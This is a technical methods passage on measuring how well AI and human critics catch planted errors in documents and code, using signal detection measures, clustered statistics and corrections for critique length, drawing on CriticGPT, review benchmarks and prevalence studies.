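The variance formula assumes that judgments are independent. But if five raters all miss the same obscure error, the five misses are mostly evidence about that error. Errors in one document can also be caught or missed together, for instance because a rater skims it.

If each group contains m judgments whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a hit rate is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

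1 + (m − 1)ρ

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tested each model on 160 planted defects, four in each run. If outcomes in the same run had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 2.5 and the 160 defects would be equivalent to 64 independent ones. The paper also counts the runs in which a model missed all four defects, and an unusually high count would reveal such clustering. Litvak planted ten errors in each paper, so even a correlation of 0.1 within papers would make his 100 errors equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

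*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) handles repeated judgments with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows outcomes in the same cluster to be correlated. It groups the judgments into 145 clusters, one for each planted error. This accounts for some errors being harder than others, but not for any similarity between errors in the same manuscript.

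Bootstrapping whole documents is simpler and works for almost any score. For a test with 50 flawed and 50 clean documents, the analyst would:

1. draw 50 flawed documents at random from the original 50, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. do the same for the clean documents, or draw matched pairs if each flawed document has a clean version;
3. keep every judgment that came with each drawn document, and recalculate d′;
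4. repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two raters who judged the same documents, the analyst should calculate the difference between their scores within each draw. A document that is hard for both raters affects both scores, so much of that noise cancels out. Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers this way, though with only 15 papers in each field.

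Bootstrapping can't show how uncertain a perfect hit rate is, because if a rater caught all 50 errors, every resample also has a perfect hit rate. Sun and colleagues add that researchers often bootstrap intervals for areas under free-response curves, and that these intervals may lack theoretical justification.

### A regression that estimates d′

Probit regression predicts z of the probability that a rater flags a document. Let x be 1 for a flawed document and 0 for a clean one:

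z(probability of a flag) = β₀ + β₁x

This gives z(F) = β₀ for clean documents and z(H) = β₀ + β₁ for flawed ones, so β₁ = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. Fitting the model to rater A's verdicts gives β₀ = −1.28 and β₁ = 1.53. Vuorre's tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains how to fit such models.

A mixed model adds terms for the individual rater r and document d:

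z(probability of a flag) = β₀ + uᵣ + w_d + (β₁ + vᵣ)x

Here uᵣ is the rater's readiness to flag, vᵣ is how far the rater's sensitivity is above or below average, and w_d is how suspicious the document looks to all raters. The model treats each set of terms as a sample from a bell curve and estimates that curve's spread. J and K would differ in uᵣ, so β₁ can measure their shared sensitivity. To test whether AI help raises sensitivity, a researcher would add one term for help and another for help multiplied by x. The coefficient of the second term is the change in d′.

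Statisticians call rater and document effects crossed random effects, because each rater sees many documents and each document has many raters. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) concludes that models with crossed random effects best control false positives when a finding is meant to hold for other participants and other stimuli. These models are difficult to fit to very large datasets. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) makes this easier by combining three simpler models, each of which omits some of the random effects.

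The β₁ of a mixed model isn't directly comparable with a d′ from pooled rates. β₁ is larger than the pooled d′ because it measures sensitivity after removing the differences between raters and documents. If uᵣ and w_d have a combined variance of 1 and sensitivity is the same for everyone, a β₁ of 2.0 corresponds to a pooled d′ of 2.0/√2, or 1.41.

### Readers and cases as samples

Radiologists often compare two imaging methods by having several readers examine the same cases with both, a design called a multi-reader multi-case study. A hospital wants to know how a method would perform with its own staff and patients, so the analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much the benefit of one method over the other varies between readers, and accounts for the correlation between their results due to the shared cases. Several observations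 on one patient can also be correlated, and *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, a tutorial in the journal *Radiology*, explains how to account for this.

The approach also applies to planted errors, treating raters as readers and documents as cases. Suppose raters' true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.4, and one rater's estimate from 50 documents of each kind has a sampling variance of 0.09, as A's does. Suppose also that a third of this variance comes from documents that are hard or easy for everyone. The standard error of the raters' average d′ is then as follows.

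| Raters | Documents of each kind | Treating all judgments as independent | Treating raters and documents as samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With five raters and 50 documents of each kind, the naive calculation underestimates the uncertainty by half. Recruiting more raters helps, but with 50 documents the standard error cannot fall below 0.17, because all the raters rate the same documents.

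Another run of the same AI critic is a repeated measurement and does not count as another rater. A study of three or five models has too few to estimate how much models in general vary. It is better to treat the models as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to them, while still treating the documents as a sample.

### What to report

A planted-error study should publish:

- the raw numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for every rater and condition, so that others can recalculate d′ in their own way;
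- the correction for extreme rates, and whether it was applied to all rates or only to those of 0 and 1;
- the unit of resampling or clustering, such as the document or the planted error, and how many of these units there were;
- each rater's operating point, before any pooling or averaging.

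## Critique length and number of complaints as confounds

A critic can raise its catch rate by complaining more. Suppose each complaint has a 15% chance of naming the planted error, independently of the others. A critique with two complaints catches the error 28% of the time (1 − 0.85²), and one with five catches it 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), even though the critic's judgement is no better. If 70% of the complaints are valid, the average number of invalid ones per critique rises from 0.6 to 1.5.

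More generally, let n be the number of complaints, q the chance that each names the planted error, and v the share that are valid:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

false complaints per document = n(1 − v)

Changing n moves the critic along a single free-response curve. The critic reaches a better curve only if q or v improves.

Two code-review tools in the study by Zeng and colleagues come close to this pattern.

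| Tool | Problems reported per pull request | False positives per pull request | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Reviewer | 2.55 | 2.44 | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-Reviewer | 4.91 | 4.70 | 4.3% | 23.1% |

Llama-Reviewer found twice the share of known issues, but it also reported almost twice as many problems, and each report was about as likely to be right. Its F1 score was higher too (7.2% against 6.1%), so F1 does not remove the effect of reporting more problems.

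The formula probably overstates how much extra complaints raise the chance of catching the planted error. Critics tend to put their strongest complaints first, so the fifth is less likely than the first to identify the error. Dividing catches by the number of complaints therefore doesn't remove the confound, because it favours critics that stop early.

### Length in the CriticGPT study

In the 2024 CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more spurious complaints. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

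Differences in critique length complicate McAleese and colleagues' comparison of models with human contractors. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. From reading the critiques, McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors' shorter reviews, their missing knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and the difficulty of the bugs. No experiment gave people and models the same number of comments, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

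Length cannot explain every result in the study. The researchers also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. On bugs that contractors had already noticed, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall, whereas extra comments alone would have raised recall without improving precision. The same CriticGPT model was more precise than the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training, but it could be less comprehensive, so this second comparison doesn't show which model was better at recognising bugs.

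### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues also built a method for choosing how long a critique should be, called Force Sampling Beam Search. A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the answer, known as highlights, each followed by a comment. The method generates many critiques and selects one:

1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick a passage to criticise, and sample four continuations.
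2. Score the four critiques with a reward model, which has learned to predict contractors' overall ratings, and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ends each critique, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight. Add the opening marker again, so that the model must make another comment, and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Repeat the scoring and extending until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28.
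5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Critiques from the early rounds remain candidates, so a short one can still be selected. For example, suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique is selected. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one is selected. The totals are equal at 0.2.

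The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights. Unless they state otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the setting that averages four. Each setting gives one point on a graph of comprehensiveness against spurious claims, and the points form a trade-off curve. Longer critiques left out fewer serious problems but contained more spurious claims.

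Plotting the curve also makes comparing models fairer. ChatGPT became more comprehensive with the same search and reward model, but no setting made it as precise as CriticGPT could be. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that lay beyond the curve for models alone.

McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would be best for people who rate answers to train a model. Finding out would require collecting separate training data at each point on the curve and comparing the resulting models, which they considered too expensive. A catch rate for CriticGPT therefore describes one chosen point on that curve.

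A later OpenAI team faced the same choice with a code reviewer that it put into everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) control the trade-off with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They accepted somewhat lower recall so that programmers would trust the comments, and they call this balance an "opinionated guess". For automatic checks during training, they instead prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms.

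### Litvak's leaderboard

Litvak published the number of findings beside the number of planted errors caught, so his results show how closely the two are correlated. He drew the errors from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made later ones harder, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure. A language model judged which findings matched the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked a few cases.

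| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Findings | Findings per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

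Ranking all eleven systems by findings gives nearly the same order as ranking them by catches. Apart from a tie at 60 catches, only the top two change places. Litvak notes the trend himself.

The table provides little evidence about performance at equal length. If Reviewer3 made 512 findings, each as likely to match an error as its present ones, it would catch about 77 errors, more than GPT-5.5 did. If we kept a random 125 of GPT-5.5's 512 findings, about 17 of its 71 catches would remain (assuming one matching finding per error), well below Reviewer3's 30. But both calculations are biased in Reviewer3's favor, because its additional findings would probably be weaker than the ones it chose to report, and GPT-5.5 would not cut findings at random if it had to shorten its list.

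The top two rows are more informative. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught five more errors while reporting 192 fewer findings, so the number of findings can't explain its lead. However, Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from a gap of a few errors.

### Pooling several reviewers

Combining reviewers' lists also increases the number of complaints. Litvak's best system caught 71 errors, the nine configurations of general-purpose models together caught 91, and all eleven systems together caught 93. The eleven lists contain 3,641 findings before duplicates are removed, or about 364 per paper. All eleven systems together caught 22 more errors than the best system alone, with 3,129 more findings, or about 142 for each additional error caught.

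Volume is probably not the whole explanation. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and repeated runs of one model did not catch additional errors. This suggests that the pool benefited from differences between models, although he did not vary the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The systems were still far from independent, since independent systems with the same individual catch rates would together have caught practically all 100 errors.

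Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar gain. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and tested six models in OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. In a set of 24 papers, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and all six models together caught 83.3%. The pooled result combines six lists of complaints, so a fairer comparison would let GPT-5.5 make as many complaints as the pool.

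OpenAIReview also caught more errors than a single prompt did with every model tested. Nguyen and colleagues say the main advantage of such systems is that they produce more comments, and cite averages of 19 per paper for OpenAIReview and 3.7 for the single prompt. But the first average is for GPT-5.5 and the second is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model. When both use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAIReview averages about 13 comments and catches 55.8% of errors, while the single prompt averages 3.7 and catches 31.0%. If every comment had the same chance of catching an error, going from 3.7 comments to 13 would raise the catch rate from 31% to about 73%. The extra comments could therefore account for the whole improvement, though this is only a rough check because the comment counts and catch rates come from different sets of papers.

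Other results in the study fit this explanation less well. With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5's catch rate rose from 67% to 83% for false claims, but only from 46% to 47% for small changes to equations. Spreading comments evenly over a paper should have raised both rates. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Reviewer3's catch rate of 26.5% to its short, prioritised lists. But Reviewer3 averaged 7.4 comments, twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash made with the single prompt, and caught no more errors.

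Nguyen and colleagues, like Litvak, did not measure precision on the altered papers. When they offered OpenAIReview to the public, users upvoted 407 comments and downvoted 283. A language model classified 109 of the downvoted comments as false positives and 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so we can't infer an error rate for the rest from these votes.

In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a study of data that software had extracted from scientific papers, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) count false flags when they combine checks. They generated artificial collections of about 1,300 measurements, 15% of them wrong. The checks tested whether values were physically possible, satisfied known equations, agreed with other reports of the same quantity, and fitted a model's predictions.

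| Check | Errors caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between reports | 58% | 98% |
| Model's predictions | 72% | 84% |
| All checks combined | 81% | 85% |

Adding the other checks to the model's predictions raised the catch rate by nine points without lowering precision, because those checks rarely flag a correct value. Adding the model to a more precise check, such as agreement between reports, would catch more errors, but a larger share of the flags would be wrong. A pool of reviewers could resemble either case, depending on how many false complaints each new member adds, which Litvak's counts do not show.

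The percentages will not carry over to critiques, or even to other databases, because Manoj and colleagues chose the mix of errors and made the property fairly easy for a model to predict. They report that precision dropped to 55% when only 5% of the values were wrong. On real data, they applied a different set of simple checks to 112 values that their extraction pipeline had accepted from three papers. The checks flagged 29 values, including 21 of the 30 that were demonstrably defective.

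### Equal budgets and the top k complaints

The most direct remedy is to set the same limit on the number of complaints for every critic. *FLAWS* allows each model at most ten excerpts per paper, ranked by importance, and limits the length of each excerpt. Without the length limit, a model could quote the whole paper as one excerpt and always include the error. The benchmark reports how often the error appears in a model's top three excerpts and in its top ten.

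| Model | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

DeepSeek and Grok are level in the top three, but DeepSeek leads by nearly 12 points in the top ten. Claude is behind Gemini in the top three and ahead in the top ten. Reporting only one value of k would have hidden these differences.

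Models can return at most ten excerpts, so a model that returns only four gets the same top-four and top-ten scores, and the top-ten column can still favor longer lists. Requiring exactly ten would remove that difference but force a careful critic to invent complaints about a nearly sound paper. A limit on complaints must also define what counts as one, since a critic can put three problems in a single comment. The limit must apply to all reviewers, unlike the five-issue limit that Kim and colleagues set only for AI reviewers.

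Catch rate within the top k is only meaningful if critics rank their complaints. A reviewer who follows the order of the paper may reach the worst error last. With a good ranking, readers can find many of the errors by checking a small part of the list. Manoj and colleagues sorted their artificial data by how suspicious each value looked and found 64% of the errors in the top 10% of the list. The maximum possible was 67%, because 15% of the values were wrong. About 96% of the values in the top 10% were errors, compared with about 57% in the next 5%. The right k therefore depends on how quickly this share falls and on how much the reader can check.

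### Whole curves instead of points

Researchers can avoid choosing a single number of complaints, k, by asking each critic for two, five and ten complaints and plotting hits against false complaints as a free-response curve. If one critic's curve lies above another's at every number of false complaints, its advantage does not come from making more complaints.

Such curves need more runs and a judgement on every unmatched complaint. The instructions may also change more than length. For example, a critic told to be brief may report only the most serious problems. If the planted errors are minor, its catch rate will then fall even though it noticed them.

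When full curves are impractical, it helps to report a measure of noise beside the catch rate. Pereira and colleagues had code reviewers criticise and revise their own comments. With all four underlying models, the revised reviews detected more of the known defects and had a larger share of useful comments, so revision did not simply add noise, though the gain in detection for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance. Revised reviews by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 detected almost the same share of defects (33.7% and 33.0%), but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini.

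### Length as a covariate

When the critiques already exist, an analyst can adjust for length with a regression such as

z(probability of a catch) = β₀ + β₁ × critic + β₂ × log(number of complaints)

where "critic" is 1 for an AI critique and 0 for a human one. β₁ then estimates the difference between AI and human critiques with the same number of complaints. The estimate is trustworthy only if their lengths overlap. If people make one to three complaints and the AI makes six to ten, no critiques are comparable, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the relationship.

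The adjustment can also remove a real advantage, because a reviewer who sees more errors has more to report. Suppose each paper in a set has eight genuine flaws, including a planted one that is as easy to find as the others. Reviewer V recognises six of the eight and reviewer W recognises three. Both also make one false complaint per paper.

| | Reviewer V | Reviewer W |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per paper | 7 | 4 |
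| False complaints per paper | 1 | 1 |
| Catch rate with all complaints | 75% | 38% |
| Catch rate with four complaints chosen at random | 43% | 38% |

V finds twice as many flaws as W with no more false complaints, but equalising the number of complaints reduces V's lead from 37 points to 5. Equalising is a mistake here because the length of V's list is a result of V's skill. Controlling for list length in the regression would be the same mistake.

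A better comparison holds the number of false complaints equal. At one false complaint per paper, V catches 75% of planted errors and W catches 38%. This requires someone to check whether the complaints that match no planted error are valid, because counting real flaws that weren't planted as false complaints would give V 6.25 false complaints per paper and W 3.6.

The number of complaints is also related to the quality of the document. Nguyen and colleagues compared conference papers that had many citations, awards or high review scores with papers that did poorly on those measures. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 15.8 comments on the stronger papers and 22.2 on the weaker ones. Citations and scores are rough guides to quality, but the pattern held for every model tested. Adjusting for critique length across different papers would remove some of this signal, so critics should review the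 same documents, and the analyst should compare their critiques of each one.

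## How error frequency, costs and presentation move the criterion

Rater A, from the earlier example, could catch from 15 to 47 of the 50 planted errors, depending on the threshold. The best threshold depends on how many documents contain errors and on how serious misses and false alarms are.

### The best threshold

Suppose that a share p of documents contain an error and that correct decisions cost nothing. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often flawed documents produce it than sound ones do. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the document is flawed. Flagging is the cheaper choice when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The rater should therefore flag a document whenever the likelihood ratio is above

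β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have a value. The cost of a false alarm is then the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and the cost of a miss is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss.

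If both mistakes cost the same, β is 1 when half of the documents have errors and 19 when 5% do. For normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 0 at the midpoint between the curves and rises by d′ for each unit of evidence, so the best criterion is c = ln(β)/d′. Rater A, with a d′ of 1.53, should aim for these rates:

| Documents with an error | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
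|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | −1.51 | 99% | 77% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 1.92 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 10 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 64% | 12% |

The third row is the best A can do under those conditions, even though it looks like terrible reviewing. In 1,000 documents, A would make about 47 mistakes, slightly fewer than the 50 misses of a rater who flags nothing. With the first row's threshold, A would make 222 mistakes, nearly all false alarms. A's actual c of 0.51 is close to the best value in the fourth row, but it is too cautious for the balanced test unless a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

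The p in the formula should be the best available estimate of the chance that the document at hand contains an error, so a warning from another source changes it. Suppose an alarm system catches 80% of errors and goes off for 10% of sound documents. If 5% of documents are flawed, an alarm raises the chance of an error to 30%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. With equal costs, β is then 2.4 after an alarm and 86 without one. Douer and Meyer point out that a person with a reliable aid should flag more readily after an alarm and less readily without one.

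### Costs in deployed code review

Trębacz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single complaints. OpenAI's code reviewer should show a programmer the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding is worth showing if this quantity is positive, which requires

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

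For example, suppose a programmer needs five minutes to check a finding and loses another ten if it is false. A finding that would save an hour is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 21%, but one that would save ten minutes needs a chance above 75%. If it would save only four minutes, it isn't worth showing even if it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about comments on style, citing a typo in a personal research notebook.

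They publish no values for these costs, so readers can't use the formula to check whether they chose the right balance. If false alarms erode programmers' trust in the tool, each one takes time to dismiss and also makes programmers less likely to read later, correct findings. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures are consistent with a precise reviewer, but they don't include the bugs that a reviewer more willing to comment would have reported. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which would make each miss more harmful.

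Their preference for over-sensitive checks during training follows from the same formula, because no programmer has to read the findings. False alarms can still do harm there, since a model that learns to satisfy such a check may write overly cautious code.

### Raters who expect errors

Participants in a planted-error study have reasons to flag readily that people at work don't have. They may suspect that many of the documents contain errors, which raises p. Their false alarms also have little consequence, because no author has to answer them. Instructions can have a similar effect on AI raters. Chen and colleagues, for example, told their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims.

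Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, made a rare comparison of how radiologists read the same cases at work and in a study. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the cases, and six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

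| | At work (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were more willing to flag cases in the laboratory than at work. Their d′ was also higher in the laboratory, but with only 50 cases of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference. The difference in false alarms was not significant on its own either. Some of the 15 cancers missed at work were not hard to see, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them.

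The settings differed in more than frequency. A false alarm could send a healthy woman for further tests in the clinic but had no consequences in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder with real patients. They could not completely separate the factors, because raising the cancer rate in the clinic would have revealed the experiment, and a realistic rate in the laboratory would have required thousands of normal cases.

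Telling participants that errors are rare may not be enough to reproduce working conditions. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations based on experience affect search differently from those based on instructions.

### Whether rarity changes the criterion or the search

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), where people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. In later experiments, lowering only the frequency of targets has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

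A higher miss rate could mean a stricter threshold or poorer detection. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. The d′ calculated from these averages barely changes (2.26 and 2.40), while c rises from 0.93 to 1.45. The rise in c is a little over half the optimal shift calculated from the formula for β if costs stay the same, so people seem to adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

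*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criteria were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity differed by only 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). The true criterion shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis. Even so, the evidence is much stronger for a shift in criterion than for a change in sensitivity.

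Lapses in the search itself may still occur when the average is near zero. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguish how much evidence people need to report a target from when they stop looking. When targets are rare, people also stop looking sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lost attention. In Fleck and Mitroff (2007), *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, misses fell sharply when people could correct a response, which suggests that some were hasty reactions. In later experiments with luggage X-rays, letting people correct their responses did not remove the effect of target rarity.

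These explanations have different consequences for document review. If misses were penalized more heavily, a reviewer who had noticed a doubtful calculation but let it pass might report it. A reviewer who had skimmed the page would have no evidence of the error, so a lower threshold would only add complaints about other things.

The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items one at a time became readier to apply a category as examples of it became rarer. In one task they identified unethical scientific experiments, which is closer to document review than searching a picture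 is. Peer reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so we can't assume that they become more cautious when errors are rare.

Organisations can also use frequency and payoffs to move the criterion deliberately. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, kept observers more willing to report targets after targets became rare again. A company could try the same with planted errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also reduce the low-prevalence effect.

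### Labelling and code review

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments with people who label data for AI systems, in which miss rates fell and false-alarm rates rose as target items became more common. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced both kinds of mistake. It did not reduce misses in one condition where only 10% of items were targets, because individual labellers already missed more than half of the targets. If each of five labellers independently has a 55% chance of missing a target, the majority will miss it 59% of the time. Combining reviewers' judgments therefore can't correct a threshold that is too strict if all the reviewers share it.

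No comparable experiment seems to have varied the share of flawed changes in code review. *First Come First Served* (2022) instead varied presentation by placing one of two defects first in a code change and the other last. Participants found the corner-case defect 61% of the time (34 of 56) when it came first and 36% (18 of 50) when it came last. The difference for the other defect, a missing "break" statement, was smaller (52% and 43%) and not significant. Participants generally believed position had made no difference. These are only hit rates, so they can't show whether reviewers became less attentive towards the end or stricter about what to report.

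### Claims of checking

In the restaurant study, Chen and colleagues kept the share of flawed recommendations at one half and changed what the five models saw beside them. Each model judged every recommendation three times under every condition. The assistant's account of its own work, which the researchers call a procedural trace, came in four versions:

| Account | Content | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
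| None | The recommendation alone | 39% |
| Concise | Four steps summarising the choice | 50% |
| Detailed | Seven steps, with a check of each requirement | 60% |
| Flawed verification | The detailed account plus a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement | 60% |

In a flawed recommendation, that last claim was false, because it named the requirement the restaurant violated. A template produced all the accounts, and none was evidence that anybody had checked anything. Hit rates stayed near 100% despite these assurances, but each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.63). Leaving out any single task hardly changed this figure.

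The researchers argue that the models responded to claims of checking rather than to length, partly because the longest account produced no more false alarms than the detailed one. But the longest account had only one more step than the detailed one, so the results might have been much the same even if the models were responding to length. A long account that made no claims about checking would be a better test.

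The false-alarm rates in the table come from the condition in which the review excerpts did not name the restaurant. Adding the names cut the odds of a false alarm by 66%, but in three of the models false alarms still rose as the accounts got longer.

| Model | Unlabelled: no account → longest | Labelled: no account → longest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | Little change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | Little change |
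| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |

Chen and colleagues describe the two Claude models as robust, but with unlabelled evidence, the interval for Opus 4.6's estimated effect is wide enough to include the estimate for Gemma. These data therefore don't establish a difference between those two models. The contrast is clearer with labelled evidence. Both robust models come from Anthropic, so the study can't show whether size, training or something else makes them robust.

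The reasons models gave for their false alarms help explain the effect of labels. Two judge models sorted the reasons for all 934 false alarms, and human annotators mostly agreed with them on a sample. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the model's reason was that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels eliminated that reason, which had accounted for roughly 355 false alarms, but the total fell by only 250, from 592 to 342. Rejections because no review confirmed a requirement rose from about 65 to 165. Some models apparently kept rejecting the same kind of recommendation but gave a different reason, so the stated reason was not always the cause.

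### Whether sensitivity stayed the same

In 98.1% of hits, the model named the requirement that the restaurant violated. This is good evidence that the models found the errors and did not just reject everything. In the Nashville task, which had three requirements, a model that picked one at random would be right a third of the time. The published false-alarm rate counts rejections of the correct restaurant for any reason, whereas a matching rate would count only rejections based on the requirement that the wrong restaurant violated, such as a complaint that Le Sel is too expensive.

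The rise in false alarms is well supported for these tasks, but the evidence that sensitivity did not change is much weaker. With unlabelled evidence and the longest account, the hit rate was 100%, so the published d′ depends on the correction for extreme rates. Even if the 285 verdicts behind that hit rate were independent, the true hit rate could be as low as 98.7%, so the true d′ could be anything from about 2.0 upward.

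A loss of sensitivity could also produce these results. A long account might make sound recommendations look more suspicious, because it contains more claims that the model can't confirm, without changing how flawed ones look. The clean curve would then move towards the flawed one. A shift of 0.53 standard deviations would raise false alarms from 39% to 60% with no change in the threshold. Because hits were already at the ceiling, a lower threshold would have produced almost the same figures.

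Labelling the evidence may well have improved sensitivity, because labels give a model information it needs to tell a sound recommendation from a flawed one. Chen and colleagues treat the effect of labels as a change in criterion. Qwen3-Next-80B's published criterion values imply that, with the longest account, it caught every flawed recommendation whether or not the evidence had labels, which puts its d′ at about 0.7 without labels and 2.0 with them.

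### When the extra suspicion pays

The extra false alarms do the same harm whichever explanation is right. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, adding a detailed account reduces misses from 7 to 0 and raises false alarms from 195 to 300. The account is therefore worth adding only if a miss does at least as much harm as 15 false alarms (105/7). This figure is imprecise because it rests on four missed errors in the experiment. With two misses, it would have been about 30.

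It also assumes that half of the recommendations are flawed. In general,

break-even cost of a miss = [(1 − p) / p] × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in hit rate)

If 5% of recommendations are flawed and the models behave as they did in the experiment, the detailed account is worth including only if a miss is at least 285 times as harmful as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before a susceptible model sees it, and the case for this is stronger when the assistant is usually right.

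## Whether AI critiques raise human sensitivity or loosen the criterion

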